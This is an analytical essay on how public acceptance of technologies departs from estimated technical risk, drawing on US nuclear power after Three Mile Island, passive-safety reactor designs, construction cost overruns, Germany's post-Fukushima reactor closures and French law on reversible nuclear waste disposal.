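# How changing public acceptance constrains technology design, and what that means for science-only AI

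## Technical risk and public acceptance, and how each is measured

Before a technology comes into wide use, engineers, toxicologists or epidemiologists usually estimate how likely it is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. People's willingness to live beside it, buy it or take it is measured separately, and can fall even when the estimated risk falls. American nuclear power in the early 1980s is a well-documented example. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The industry and its regulator responded with new equipment, procedures and training, and *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984) estimated that a core melt had become three to six times less likely than before the accident. Yet American utilities were ordering no new reactors, and between 1978 and 1983 they cancelled 58 that they had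 ordered or begun to build.

The lack of new US reactor orders after the Three Mile Island accident partly reflected public opinion, but it also owed a good deal to interest rates and management. The last order dated from 1978, the year before the accident. Electricity demand was growing at about 2% a year, where utilities had been used to 7%. Reactors due in the 1980s cost between $1,100 and $3,500 or more per kilowatt, against an average of $587 for those utilities had completed before 1981. Polls at the time did show that fewer than half of Americans wanted more nuclear power, and Weinberg and colleagues traced a large share of the cost overruns, at least indirectly, to worry about safety. It is also hard to separate public opinion from other influences on the use of waste stores, crops and vaccines. This matters for a science-only AI, a proposed system trained on science and engineering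 and kept from learning about people, because it could calculate a design's risk without any data on whether people would accept it.

### Risk, acceptance and acceptability

*Technical risk* is the probability and severity of harm as engineers, toxicologists or epidemiologists estimate them. For a reactor, it might be the chance of a core melt per year of operation and the number of deaths expected if radioactive material escapes. *Public acceptance* is what people actually support or tolerate, as shown by polls, purchases, votes and uptake. *Ethical acceptability* is whether people ought to accept the technology, which polls alone cannot settle.

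Public acceptance of a technology can differ widely from its technical risk. Cars kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016, *What makes risk acceptable*). Acceptance can also differ from ethical acceptability. A town can vote to host a store for nuclear waste that stays hazardous for more than 100,000 years, but most of the people a leak might harm are not yet born and cannot vote. A town could also reject a project that would do it almost no harm and greatly benefit its neighbours. Some researchers hoped to avoid these problems by finding a level of risk that society as a whole considers tolerable. *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) reviews the search for these "socially acceptable" thresholds and the factors that hamper formal methods in controversial public debates.

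Public acceptance limits which designs companies and governments can build, sell or use. This *acceptance limit* can tighten or loosen while the design stays the same. An *intermediary*, meaning a regulator, legislature, retailer or ministry, usually applies it in the public's name, and its decision may not match public opinion. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, kept the undamaged reactor next door shut for years while it let others of the same type run. Weinberg and colleagues asked whether the Commission had a clear idea of what this achieved or had given way to public and political upheaval.

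### Measuring acceptance

Pollsters began asking Americans about nuclear energy only in the mid-1970s, almost two decades after the first commercial plant started up. By 1976 Alvin Weinberg, who later led the 1984 study, was describing public acceptance as "the question that we missed rather badly". The US National Academies committee that quotes him in *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) considers polls good for a general impression of how a community feels, but poor at showing why or how firmly. High support for a hypothetical plant does not necessarily make a real one easier to site. Results also depend on the pollster. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has found more support than opposition in every period except around the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Other pollsters have tended to find opinion drifting back to an even split a few years after each accident.

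Measured support for a technology can depend heavily on the question asked. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power and 25% wanted less. When the same survey asked about building a nuclear plant in the respondent's own area, 45% were in favour and 53% opposed. This partly supports the common view that people like nuclear power until it comes close, since only 71% of those who wanted more emphasis favoured a local plant. But that group accounts for about 33 of the 45 points in favour, so about 12 points came from people who had not asked for more emphasis. The national question also offered a middle answer ("the same") that the local one lacked. Neither figure is the true level of support, and a government drafting an energy strategy needs the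 national one, while a company looking for a site needs the local one.

Naming an energy source can also change how much of it people choose. The National Academies committee describes an experiment in which 1,226 Americans put together an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. All of them saw the same figures for the performance, emissions, deaths and illness of six energy sources, but only half saw the sources' names. Participants gave nuclear about 19% of the total when they saw its name and about 26% when they didn't.

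Behaviour is firmer evidence than opinion, but each measure of behaviour has its own distortions. A shopper who buys a food has paid for it, but chose from what the retailer stocked, at the price on the shelf, and perhaps without knowing how the food was made. A referendum decision doesn't reflect how close the vote was. In 1978 Austrians voted, by less than one percentage point, against starting up the finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and the result was as binding as a landslide would have been. Vaccine uptake depends on school-entry rules, cost and the distance to a clinic as well as on confidence in the vaccine. Under a strict mandate, uptake can hold steady for years while confidence falls.

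### Why acceptance departs from the estimates

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr made an early attempt to find a rule for which risks the public accepts. He tried to infer acceptance from the behaviour of whole societies, a method called revealed preference. He assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths people tolerate from a technology, and that these patterns last long enough to be used for prediction. He estimated the benefit and the risk of death for a number of activities and plotted one against the other. Voluntary activities, such as hunting or skiing, fell on one curve, and involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, fell on a much lower one. From these curves and data on miners' wages and accidents, Starr suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk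 *R* rises with about the cube of the benefit *B*, or *R* ∝ *B*³. He also proposed that people judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of death from disease.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce the cube law. For the miners, they subtracted the $2.00 an hour that a coal miner would have earned for the same work without the danger, and the relation between extra pay and extra risk became nearly linear. For voluntary activities, they found an exponent of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no benefit value, and Starr had placed it arbitrarily along the axis. Without that point, the exponent was about 6. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between them is not constant. With these exponents, the gap shrinks roughly eighteenfold each time the benefit doubles.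 Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative and conceded that their own fits also rested on too few points to mean much. They accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk play an important part in whether people take it.

They also objected that accident statistics record how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was. So in 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, drawn from the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to judge thirty activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power. Some rated the risk of dying and others the benefit to society. All of them then said how much safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They also rated each activity on nine qualities, such as whether people choose the exposure, whether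 skill can avert the harm and whether it can kill many people at once. Half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer.

The nine qualities largely reduced to two factors. The first, *dread*, covered how catastrophic and fatal a risk seemed and how much gut-level fear it caused. The second, *unknown risk*, covered how new, involuntary and poorly understood it seemed, and how slowly its effects appeared. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of most scales. Medical X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, were rated far more benign.

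Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. People ranked the thirty risks in nearly the same order as before (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order), and nuclear power again scored highest for dread and involuntary exposure and lowest for control. In 1978, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. By 2013 these had dropped to 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average people wanted almost no change in their safety, while they wanted cars, which they saw as less risky, to be five to eight times safer. The handgun average may hide a split between people who want far stricter control and people who want less, since agreement between participants on this question had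 also fallen by about half. Either way, perceived risk, like technical risk, is a poor measure of acceptance.

Psychometric research explains differences in resistance between technologies better than changes in resistance over time. If the ranking of risks in 2013 closely resembled that of 1978, dread alone can hardly explain why opposition rose after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima and subsided each time, though two surveys 35 years apart could have missed changes in between. In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a conceptual framework for such swings, the *social amplification of risk*, without conducting an experiment to test it. In this framework, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours pass on news of a hazard, and each can strengthen or weaken it. People's reactions then have effects of their own, such as lost sales, new rules or suspicion of related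 technologies.

Three Mile Island fits the framework well. Investigators know of nobody off the site who received more than 70 millirems of radiation, about half of what most Americans then got in a year from natural and medical sources. The regulator still stopped licensing new reactors for a year and drew up a plan of 347 actions. But because the framework allows for both strong and weak reactions, it is easier to apply after an event than before it. The alarm was also partly justified. The operators did not realise for 140 minutes that a stuck valve was draining the reactor, which was a fair reason to reconsider how well anyone understood these machines.

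The National Academies committee divides the reasons people oppose nuclear power into worries about the technology and worries about the institutions in charge of it. The second group includes secrecy, the industry's historical ties to nuclear weapons, doubt whether regulators can hold operators to account, and doubt about the risk figures themselves. The classification draws on decades of research but does not weight the reasons, so it cannot show how much of the opposition is due to distrust. It does explain why a low risk estimate may not reassure people. Someone who distrusts an institution has reason to discount its numbers, so a better number from the same source changes little. The committee adds that experts can make things worse when they compare a risk that people choose with one that others impose on them.

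### A test for each case

A drop in acceptance can be a sensible response to bad news, so a drop alone doesn't show that acceptance is independent of technical risk. For each technology, acceptance is at least partly independent of technical risk if it moved while the risk estimate stood still, moved the other way, or moved far less. This test doesn't show what moved acceptance, or whether the public or the experts had the better judgment.

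Applying the test properly requires the same measure of acceptance at two dates and a risk estimate for each date, which are rarely all available for historical cases. The energy experiment comes closest. Both groups saw the same figures for death and illness, and only one saw the names of the energy sources, yet nuclear power's share was about a quarter lower in that group. Even there, the word "nuclear" brings to mind waste and weapons, which people could reasonably take into account and which the figures for deaths and illness may not capture. For Three Mile Island, polls are a better measure of acceptance than reactor orders, because demand and cost also affected orders.

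### Disputed risk estimates

The test also assumes that there is a risk estimate to compare with, and experts can disagree about that estimate as sharply as the public does. The nuclear industry thought the results of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a large American effort to calculate the chances of reactor accidents, were too pessimistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, thought that the true frequency and consequences of core melts were higher, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. An independent review praised the study's method and widened its margins of error. Weinberg and colleagues later concluded that each side had been partly right, because before Three Mile Island core melts had been perhaps twice as likely as the study calculated, but much less radioactivity would probably have escaped.

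Risk estimates can change even when the technology does not. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times likelier to have an accident, then revised that to only twice as likely. Weinberg and colleagues, on the other side of the argument, attributed the fall in public risk partly to fewer core melts (a factor of about 5) and partly to better predictions of how much radioactivity would escape (a factor of about 20). The larger factor involved no change to any reactor, so people who ignored it were not overlooking an improvement in plant safety.

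Risk estimates are also uncertain. If the best guess for a reactor's yearly chance of a core melt could be ten times too high or too low, Weinberg and colleagues calculated that the expected number of core melts over 9,000 reactor-years (about 20 years of running 500 reactors) would be 0.23, against 0.14 if the best guess were exact. They found this reassuring, assuming that the errors follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

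Such calculations cover only the risks that analysts include. In *Light Water Reactor Safety Before and After the Three Mile Island Accident*, done in support of Weinberg's study, Phung (1985) found that safety analysis before the accident had given too little attention to human factors. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes a similar complaint about a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors that is highly reliable on paper but has been much less reliable in use. Weinberg and colleagues set aside war, sabotage, terrorism and very large earthquakes as too far-fetched for design standards. They admitted that they had no fully compelling reason for doing so, and that a verdict of "very safe" from people with long ties to the nuclear industry might look biased.

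## Nuclear reactors redesigned to win back confidence

In 1980 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that nuclear power would recover only if engineers developed reactors that the public could see were safe. Weinberg and colleagues at the Institute for Energy Analysis in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, spent two years from October 1981 looking for such reactors. They concluded that existing reactors posed low risks to the public, because changes after Three Mile Island had made core melts less likely. They still urged government and industry to develop a different kind of reactor. They realised that some readers would take this as an admission that existing reactors were unsafe, and said it was not.

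Weinberg's team wanted new reactors to meet a stricter goal than the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had proposed, which was no more than one core melt in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The team expected roughly 500 reactors to be running worldwide by 2000. If each only just met the commission's goal, a core would melt somewhere about once every 20 years. With ten times as many reactors, it would happen every two years. One reason this worried the team was that they thought a melt at any plant, even if it injured nobody, would put the money invested in all the others at risk.

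Improved versions of the conventional reactor could probably meet a stricter goal, though. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board had adapted a standard American design for a site at Sizewell, on the English coast. It increased the number of emergency diesel generators from two to four, added pumps and a backup protection system, and put a second containment building around the first. Analysts calculated that a core melt there was about 100 times less likely than at a typical American plant, for about 20% more capital cost.

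A designer who considered only calculated risk and cost might have been satisfied with the Sizewell design. Weinberg and his co-authors objected that such designs gained safety by adding equipment to already complicated plants, and that critics could always dispute probabilities calculated for so many interacting parts. The 1972 hearings on emergency cooling had lasted 23 months and filled 22,000 pages. They believed that a reactor that owed its safety to a few simple features "could profoundly increase the acceptability of nuclear energy".

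They had no survey or experiment to support this belief, and admitted they could not say how much the technology would have to improve before attitudes changed. They assumed that public dislike, regulatory disputes and rising costs all stemmed from one worry about the 15 billion curies of radioactivity inside a large reactor. If people also distrust the companies and regulators in charge, as the National Academies committee later found, a better reactor would solve only part of the problem.

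### Cooling a reactor without pumps or operators

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments left by fission go on decaying. Without cooling, this heat can melt the fuel. The usual design, the pressurised-water reactor, descends from a submarine engine and has a compact core that produces about 100 kilowatts per litre. If cooling fails, the water in a large reactor of this type heats up by about 30°C a minute even after shutdown, so pumps, valves and backup power must start working within minutes. Engineers call these *active* systems. *Passive safety* relies instead on gravity, convection or the properties of materials.

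Weinberg's team favoured the Process Inherent Ultimately Safe reactor, or PIUS. The Swedish manufacturer ASEA-ATOM began designing it in 1979, when Sweden had a moratorium on nuclear power. Its engineers wanted it to survive any plausible accident, earthquake or sabotage for at least a week without safety equipment or human action.

The core sat at the bottom of a column of hot water about 30 metres high, and a pool of cold water surrounded the whole cooling circuit. A pressurised concrete vessel, 13 metres across and 35 metres high inside, held everything. The pool water contained boron, which stops the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Large openings with no valves connected the top and bottom of the hot column to the pool.

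In normal operation, a balance of pressures kept the pool water out. The hot water, at about 270°C, was lighter than the pool water at about 50°C, so the pool pushed inward at the lower opening with roughly half an atmosphere more pressure. The circulating pumps ran at just the speed needed to cancel that push. Honeycomb grids in the openings kept the boundary between hot and cold water steady.

If the pumps stopped, because of a power cut or a broken bearing, the balance would disappear and cold borated water would flow into the core from below, stopping the chain reaction. The water would then pick up decay heat, rise through the column and return to the pool at the top, circulating for as long as the core was hotter than the pool. If the pool's own cooling had failed too, the pool would slowly heat up until a relief valve let out steam. The vessel held enough water to keep the core covered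 for about a week, after which fire engines could top it up.

The same balance was the main engineering worry, and Weinberg and colleagues asked whether it would work or instead keep the reactor shut down most of the time. In ASEA-ATOM's computer model, the boundary between the hot and cold water was stable, but the model was complicated and its accuracy uncertain, so the company and the Tennessee Valley Authority were running experiments. Maintenance crews would also have to reach the equipment through a deep pool.

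Weinberg's team estimated that the concrete vessel would cost about $150 per kilowatt, against $230 to $315 for the safety systems it would largely replace. The estimate was more hopeful than firm, because nobody had yet designed the concept in detail and the saving depended on the regulator agreeing to do without those systems. A 100-megawatt prototype would cost about $500 million and take 10 to 12 years.

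Interatom in Germany and General Atomic in the United States were proposing a modular gas-cooled reactor with a small core. Coated particles held the fuel, graphite slowed the neutrons, and helium carried the heat away. The core heated up slowly because it produced only 3 kilowatts per litre, about a thirtieth as much as a pressurised-water reactor, and the graphite could absorb a great deal of heat. If the helium escaped, the rising fuel temperature would weaken the chain reaction, and control rods in the surrounding graphite reflector would keep the reactor shut down. Decay heat would spread through the graphite and leave through the vessel wall, so the fuel would never get hot enough to release much radioactivity.

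This principle had better evidence behind it than PIUS did. A 15-megawatt reactor of the same general type had run at Jülich in Germany since 1968, and its operators had put it through various upsets to test its fail-safe behaviour. German licensing authorities had agreed that much of the rest of a modular plant could use ordinary commercial equipment, which would save money. Weinberg's team still preferred PIUS, partly because an explosion or attack that broke open a gas-cooled reactor could expose hot fuel to air.

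### What was built

Nobody built PIUS. Will Davis, a consultant to the American Nuclear Society, gave three reasons in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Inherent and engineered safety* (2013): after Three Mile Island the industry was wary of anything but a conventional water-cooled reactor, the licensing backlog made quick approval of a radical design almost impossible, and demand for electricity was so weak that no utility would try one. General Atomic's gas-cooled design was never built either, but China has since built a close relative of the German version, a pair of pebble-bed reactors at Shidao Bay that entered commercial operation in December 2023.

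Passive cooling reached the market in a more conventional reactor. Westinghouse, with support from the US Department of Energy and the utilities' research institute, used it in the AP600, a mid-sized pressurised-water design. In an emergency, gravity or compressed gas can drive water into the reactor from tanks inside the containment building. The system needs no large electricity supply and no prompt action by operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the AP600 in 1999, but it was too small to interest American utilities, so Westinghouse enlarged it into the AP1000. Four AP1000s started up in China in 2018, and two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to go three days without operators or outside power, compared with the week intended for PIUS.

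Davis thought this vindicated Weinberg's general prediction that reactors would have to be safe without intervention to win wide acceptance. But the AP600's backers also wanted a simpler and cheaper plant, so they had reasons unrelated to public opinion to choose passive cooling. Its adoption shows that designers and regulators found it useful, but is little evidence of whether the public noticed.

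### What the changes cost

Much of the money spent on safety after the early 1970s went into *backfits*, which are changes to plants already built or under construction. Weinberg and colleagues reported that the owners of 35 operating reactors had spent or were spending an average of $156 per kilowatt on backfits, or 28% of the original cost in 1983 dollars. Regulators had required over 60% of this spending. Two of the largest items were earthquake protection and fire protection, the latter after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Changes prompted by Three Mile Island were a surprisingly small part, making up only 12% and 16% of backfit spending at two utilities with nine reactors between them.

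Not all of this spending clearly improved safety. The average plant spent about $150 million on supports and engineering to withstand a strong earthquake. Many of the supports, called snubbers, failed often, and they made the pipes so rigid that ordinary heating and cooling could overstress them. In interviews, 57 managers, operators and maintenance staff at 11 utilities said that their reactors were safe, but that adding one required system on top of another might often reduce safety.

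Operating plants could absorb these costs and still compete with coal. Plants under construction had more trouble, because the rules changed while workers were building to the old ones. Between 1970 and 1978, the number of codes and standards that applied to a nuclear plant rose from 400 to 1,800, and the regulator's own guides and positions from 4 to 304. Planners' estimates of the labour needed rose from 4.8 hours per kilowatt in 1967 to 28.5 in 1980. A plant that once took six or seven years from decision to operation could now take 14, with interest rates sometimes above 15%. Detroit Edison, which was still building its Fermi 2 reactor in 1983, attributed $138 million of the reactor's extra cost to changes made after Three Mile Island.

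These figures show that costs and rules rose together, but not how much of the cost increase the rules caused. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues tried to separate the causes in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). They first compared the construction costs of 107 American plants, leaving out interest. Costs had more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Some designs could still have become cheaper with practice, so they also looked separately at the four standard designs with the most capacity. All four became more expensive as utilities built more of them, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

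They then used a Department of Energy database to split the cost of one widely used Westinghouse design into 61 accounts, such as the turbine generator, the containment building and engineering services. They calculated each account's share of the change in the plant's total cost between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, which cover engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and similar support rather than the plant itself, accounted for 72% of the increase.

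Regulation may have caused more than 28%, because a new rule can add thousands of hours of engineering while adding little concrete or steel. The database's compilers listed new safety rules first among the reasons indirect costs rose, followed by owners' and designers' reactions to those rules, and rework when designs changed. They also blamed low morale among workers, which they thought all the other problems had made worse.

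Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident. That cost depends on how much material the building uses, the price of that material, and how fast workers can put it in place. The researchers estimated how much each factor had added to the cost, then used patents, journal papers and surveys of workers to attribute the changes to broader causes.

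The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Its dimensions stayed the same until 1987, and most of the increase up to then came from slower work. Workers placed about 50% less concrete and 40% less steel per hour. Productivity fell across American construction, but five or six times faster at nuclear sites. In interviews, workers cited missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and crews who got in each other's way. About 75% of scheduled hours were unproductive.

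Interference from on-site safety inspection and quality control accounted for roughly 30% of the rise in the containment's cost over the whole period. Declines in productivity for other reasons, termed "worsening despite doing", accounted for roughly another 40%, and research and design changes for the remaining 30%. Regulation probably contributed more than the 30% from on-site interference, since some design changes also served safety. The containment's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the rest of the plant.

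After 1987, the containment building's direct cost rose mainly because of the AP1000's passive cooling. In older designs, a thin steel liner and a concrete wall worked together as one structure. Westinghouse separated them so that air could rise between them and carry heat away without fans. Each layer then had to stand on its own, and the steel had to be five times thicker. The thicker steel accounted for about 70% of the increase. Cheaper steel and faster installation of the shell offset only part of the added cost.

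Passive safety was supposed to make reactors simpler and therefore cheaper. The rest of the AP1000 may be simpler, but the plants were expensive to build. Vogtle's two new reactors were supposed to cost $14 billion, but by 2020 the estimate had reached $25 billion and was expected to rise further. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Workers on the two sites placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, so most of the overrun probably had little to do with passive cooling.

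### Did cost or opinion stop construction?

Many people in the industry have argued that money rather than public opinion ended the first wave of American reactor building. The timing supports them, since utilities had cancelled more than 30 plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Surveys after the accident, reported in a 1983 review that Davis cites, found that most people still favoured using and expanding nuclear power, though Weinberg's team cited less favourable polls. Commonwealth Edison and Florida Power and Light finished their plants in six or seven years for $1,200 to $1,500 per kilowatt, while badly managed projects under the same national rules cost twice as much or more.

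Construction costs also didn't rise this way everywhere, so the physics of reactors doesn't explain the increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found stable costs in Japan from 1980 to 2011, and lower costs in France when the same firm built the same model several times. A 2016 comparison of 349 reactors in seven countries by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs in many countries rose much more slowly than in the United States, and in some fell for a time.

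This argument wrongly treats cost and opinion as separate causes. Opinion had begun to turn against nuclear power around 1970, well before the accident, and a 1970 environmental law gave opponents grounds to challenge plants. Protests and lawsuits delayed some projects while interest built up on their loans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wrote many of its rules in response to accidents and to pressure from a worried Congress. Opinion could therefore stop a plant by making it slower and more expensive to finish, even without a vote against it.

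Slow demand and high interest rates would probably have stopped most new orders even without public opposition. Opposition made the plants already under construction more expensive, but a large part of their extra cost came from bad management and low productivity.

### Germany closes its reactors

American utilities stopped ordering reactors for many reasons, so the effect of public opinion is hard to isolate. In 2011, the German government decided within months to close working reactors that were already paid for and that technical advisers had just examined.

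In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Within days Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest German reactors to shut down. An eighth was already out of service. The government then sought advice from two expert bodies.

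The Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the environment ministry on technical questions, reported in May that German plants had larger safety margins than Fukushima against power cuts and floods. But it found no proof that several older plants would survive the crash of even a small aircraft. The newer plants were much stronger. Weinberg's team had noted in 1984 that German plants had four independent cooling circuits and thick buildings designed to withstand a direct hit from an aircraft. The Commission did not call for the plants to close.

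The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply reported two weeks later and advised closing every reactor within about ten years. Its members included scientists, politicians, churchmen and a trade unionist. The commission accepted that the Fukushima accident had not changed the risk of German reactors, but argued that the accident had changed how people saw that risk. A technically advanced country had failed to prevent or quickly control a disaster, which cast doubt on calculations that treat such events as too rare to plan for. The commission also judged that Germany could replace nuclear power with less dangerous sources. Parliament voted for the exit at the end of June. The eight idle reactors never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023.

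Acceptance of German reactors therefore fell much further than the estimate of their risk rose, which meets the test for acceptance that is partly independent of technical risk. However, most Germans had opposed nuclear power long before 2011, and an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase it out, so the 2010 decision to extend the reactors' lives was arguably the departure from public opinion. Fukushima also provided some evidence about risk, because a very large earthquake, one of the events that Weinberg's team had set aside, had led to three meltdowns. That made it reasonable to ask what else the calculations left out.

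The Ethics Commission was also judging ethical acceptability, not public opinion, so it could have concluded that the plants should stay open even if most Germans wanted them closed. Engineers had little to offer in reply, because a backfit could have strengthened the older plants against aircraft crashes but could not have answered an objection to nuclear power itself.

### Support returns, but less for a plant nearby

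American opinion has since become more favourable, though not steadily. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) tracks support for using nuclear energy for electricity since 1994, when 57% were in favour. Opinion was evenly divided in 2001, and support reached a record 62% in 2010. By 2016 a majority were opposed, the only time in the series. Support was 55% in 2023 and 61% in March 2025. Pew Research Center, which asks about building more plants, found a similar recovery, from 43% in favour in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

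Gallup suggested that low fuel prices may have reduced support for nuclear power in 2016 and that inflation may have raised it after 2021, but it didn't test either idea. The recent rise in support came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats moved most on a separate Gallup question about how much emphasis the country should put on nuclear power. The share of Democrats who wanted more emphasis rose by 10 points between 2021 and 2026, to 42%, compared with 52% of Republicans. The gap between the parties was smaller for nuclear power than for any other energy source in the survey.

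Attitudes to a plant nearby have changed less. Gallup (2026) has asked six times whether people would favour or oppose building a nuclear plant in their area:

| Year | In favour | Opposed | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 63% | 44% |
| 2004 | 37% | 59% | 37% |
| 2005 | 35% | 63% | 44% |
| 2006 | 42% | 55% | 37% |
| 2007 | 40% | 59% | 44% |
| 2026 | 45% | 53% | 34% |

Opposition to a local plant was ten points lower in 2026 than in 2005, but only two points lower than in 2006, which is within the four-point margin of error. Gallup did not ask the question between 2007 and 2026, so its polls can't show whether opposition rose after Fukushima and then fell. In 2026, 67% of women and 38% of men opposed a local plant, a larger gap than the one between Democrats and Republicans.

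None of these questions mentions the type of reactor, so they can't show directly whether passive safety raises support. The timing of the changes in support is also weak evidence for Weinberg's theory. Support reached its record in 2010, when no AP1000 was running anywhere, and fell to its lowest point six years later, while America's reactors hardly changed. It then recovered before most Americans could have had any experience of a passive plant. A proper test would describe two reactors with the same calculated risk to randomly chosen groups, and tell only one group that its reactor could cool itself. Weinberg's team didn't run this experiment. The 2050 electricity experiment described earlier suggests that safety information may not be enough, since the word "nuclear" alone put some people off.

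The federal government has loosened its rules faster than the public has changed its mind about local plants. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also told the Commission to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The Commission must also set strict limits on when it can demand design changes after construction has begun, because such demands troubled builders in the 1970s.

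In 1984 Weinberg and colleagues also wanted stable rules, standard designs and fewer backfits. But Congress had repeatedly declined to pass licensing reform, and they thought this was because promoting reform on its own made the public suspicious. They suggested that the industry offer larger safety margins in exchange. The 2025 order instead presents faster licensing as a way to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, which would require new plants in many places where, according to Gallup's figures, most residents might not want one.

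## Nuclear waste stores that must allow the waste to be taken back

Engineers wanted passive safety to protect a reactor for days, but to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of thousands of years. Their plan for the most dangerous waste, called deep geological disposal, is to put it in tunnels several hundred metres down in stable rock and seal them. The rock then holds the waste in, and nobody has to guard it, repair anything or even remember that it is there.

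France intends to make it possible to take waste back out of Cigéo, a repository that Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, wants to build near the village of Bure in the east of the country. It would take high-level waste, mainly the residue of reprocessed fuel set in glass, and long-lived intermediate-level waste, such as the metal that held the fuel. Together these make up 3% of the volume of France's radioactive waste and 99% of its radioactivity. *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026) assessed Andra's licence application for Parliament's science office. Salmon is a senator, and Amblard is a deputy who has suspended his contract with the reactor manufacturer Framatome.

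The tunnels would lie 500 metres down, in a layer of clay about 160 million years old. Water barely moves through this clay, and cracks in it close by themselves. A few radioactive elements, such as iodine and selenium, can still spread slowly through it, so safety depends on their decaying faster than they travel. Andra calculates that the dose to an adult at the surface would peak in 710,000 years at 0.00052 millisieverts a year, about 1/1,900 of the legal limit of 1 millisievert a year.

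The alternative is to keep the waste in buildings. IRSN, then the state's expert body on nuclear safety, argued in 2013 that such storage relies on maintenance and surveillance, and that nobody can guarantee a society will stay vigilant forever. It thought it wrong to knowingly impose that burden on later generations. French legislators shared its concern for later generations, but concluded that people should be able to get the waste back.

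### How reversibility entered French law

In the late 1980s Andra began exploratory work at several possible sites. Local people protested so strongly that on 9 February 1990 the prime minister's office ordered the agency to stop. Vie publique's *Traitement des matières et déchets radioactifs dans les discours publics* quotes the order, which was meant to restore calm and allow dialogue. The residents can't have been responding to a risk estimate for a repository under their own land, because Andra hadn't finished the work needed to make one.

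The prime minister asked a deputy, Christian Bataille, to review the research. Bataille later told Andra (2013) that the law of December 1991 came out of a dialogue with everyone who wanted to be heard. Drafts of that law show that deputies were already uneasy about burying waste permanently. One draft in the Sénat archives would have let only Parliament authorise irreversible burial. A later draft, also from the Sénat, required operators to remove buried products when their authorisation expired, unless a future law allowed an exception.

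The final text, which the Journal officiel printed as *Loi no 91-1381 du 30 décembre 1991* (1992), required waste management to take the rights of future generations into account. It was still a law about research, and it set out three options: separating and transmuting the long-lived elements, storing the waste for a long time near the surface, and deep disposal, which CEPN, a French research centre on radiation protection, summarised as "reversible or irreversible".

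Reversibility became compulsory in France in 2006. Bataille and other Socialist deputies proposed an amendment to add the word "reversible" to an article on the repository. The law passed that June allowed the government to license a deep repository only if waste disposal there was reversible for at least 100 years. CEPN later observed that whether to adopt reversibility was no longer in question.

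People who took part in a national debate on Cigéo in 2013 found Andra's promise that the waste would be retrievable very vague. The agency's board responded in May 2014 by defining *retrievability* as the ability to take waste packages out of a deep repository. A law of July 2016 defines *reversibility*, a broader term, as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change how the waste is managed.

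This definition lets later generations change course, but doesn't guarantee that recovering buried waste will be easy or affordable. Carvalho, Asensi and colleagues (2016), in *Amendement n° 6*, called it unsatisfactory and proposed a right to go back on the previous generation's decisions, then withdrew the proposal. Ronan Dantec, a senator who opposed the bill, warned that the definition was vague.

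The 2016 law also removed the requirement that Parliament pass a further law before the government could license the repository. The government can now license it by decree, and Parliament will next legislate after a pilot phase, in about 2060, when waste will already be underground. The 2016 vote arguably replaced the vote that Parliament would have held before licensing.

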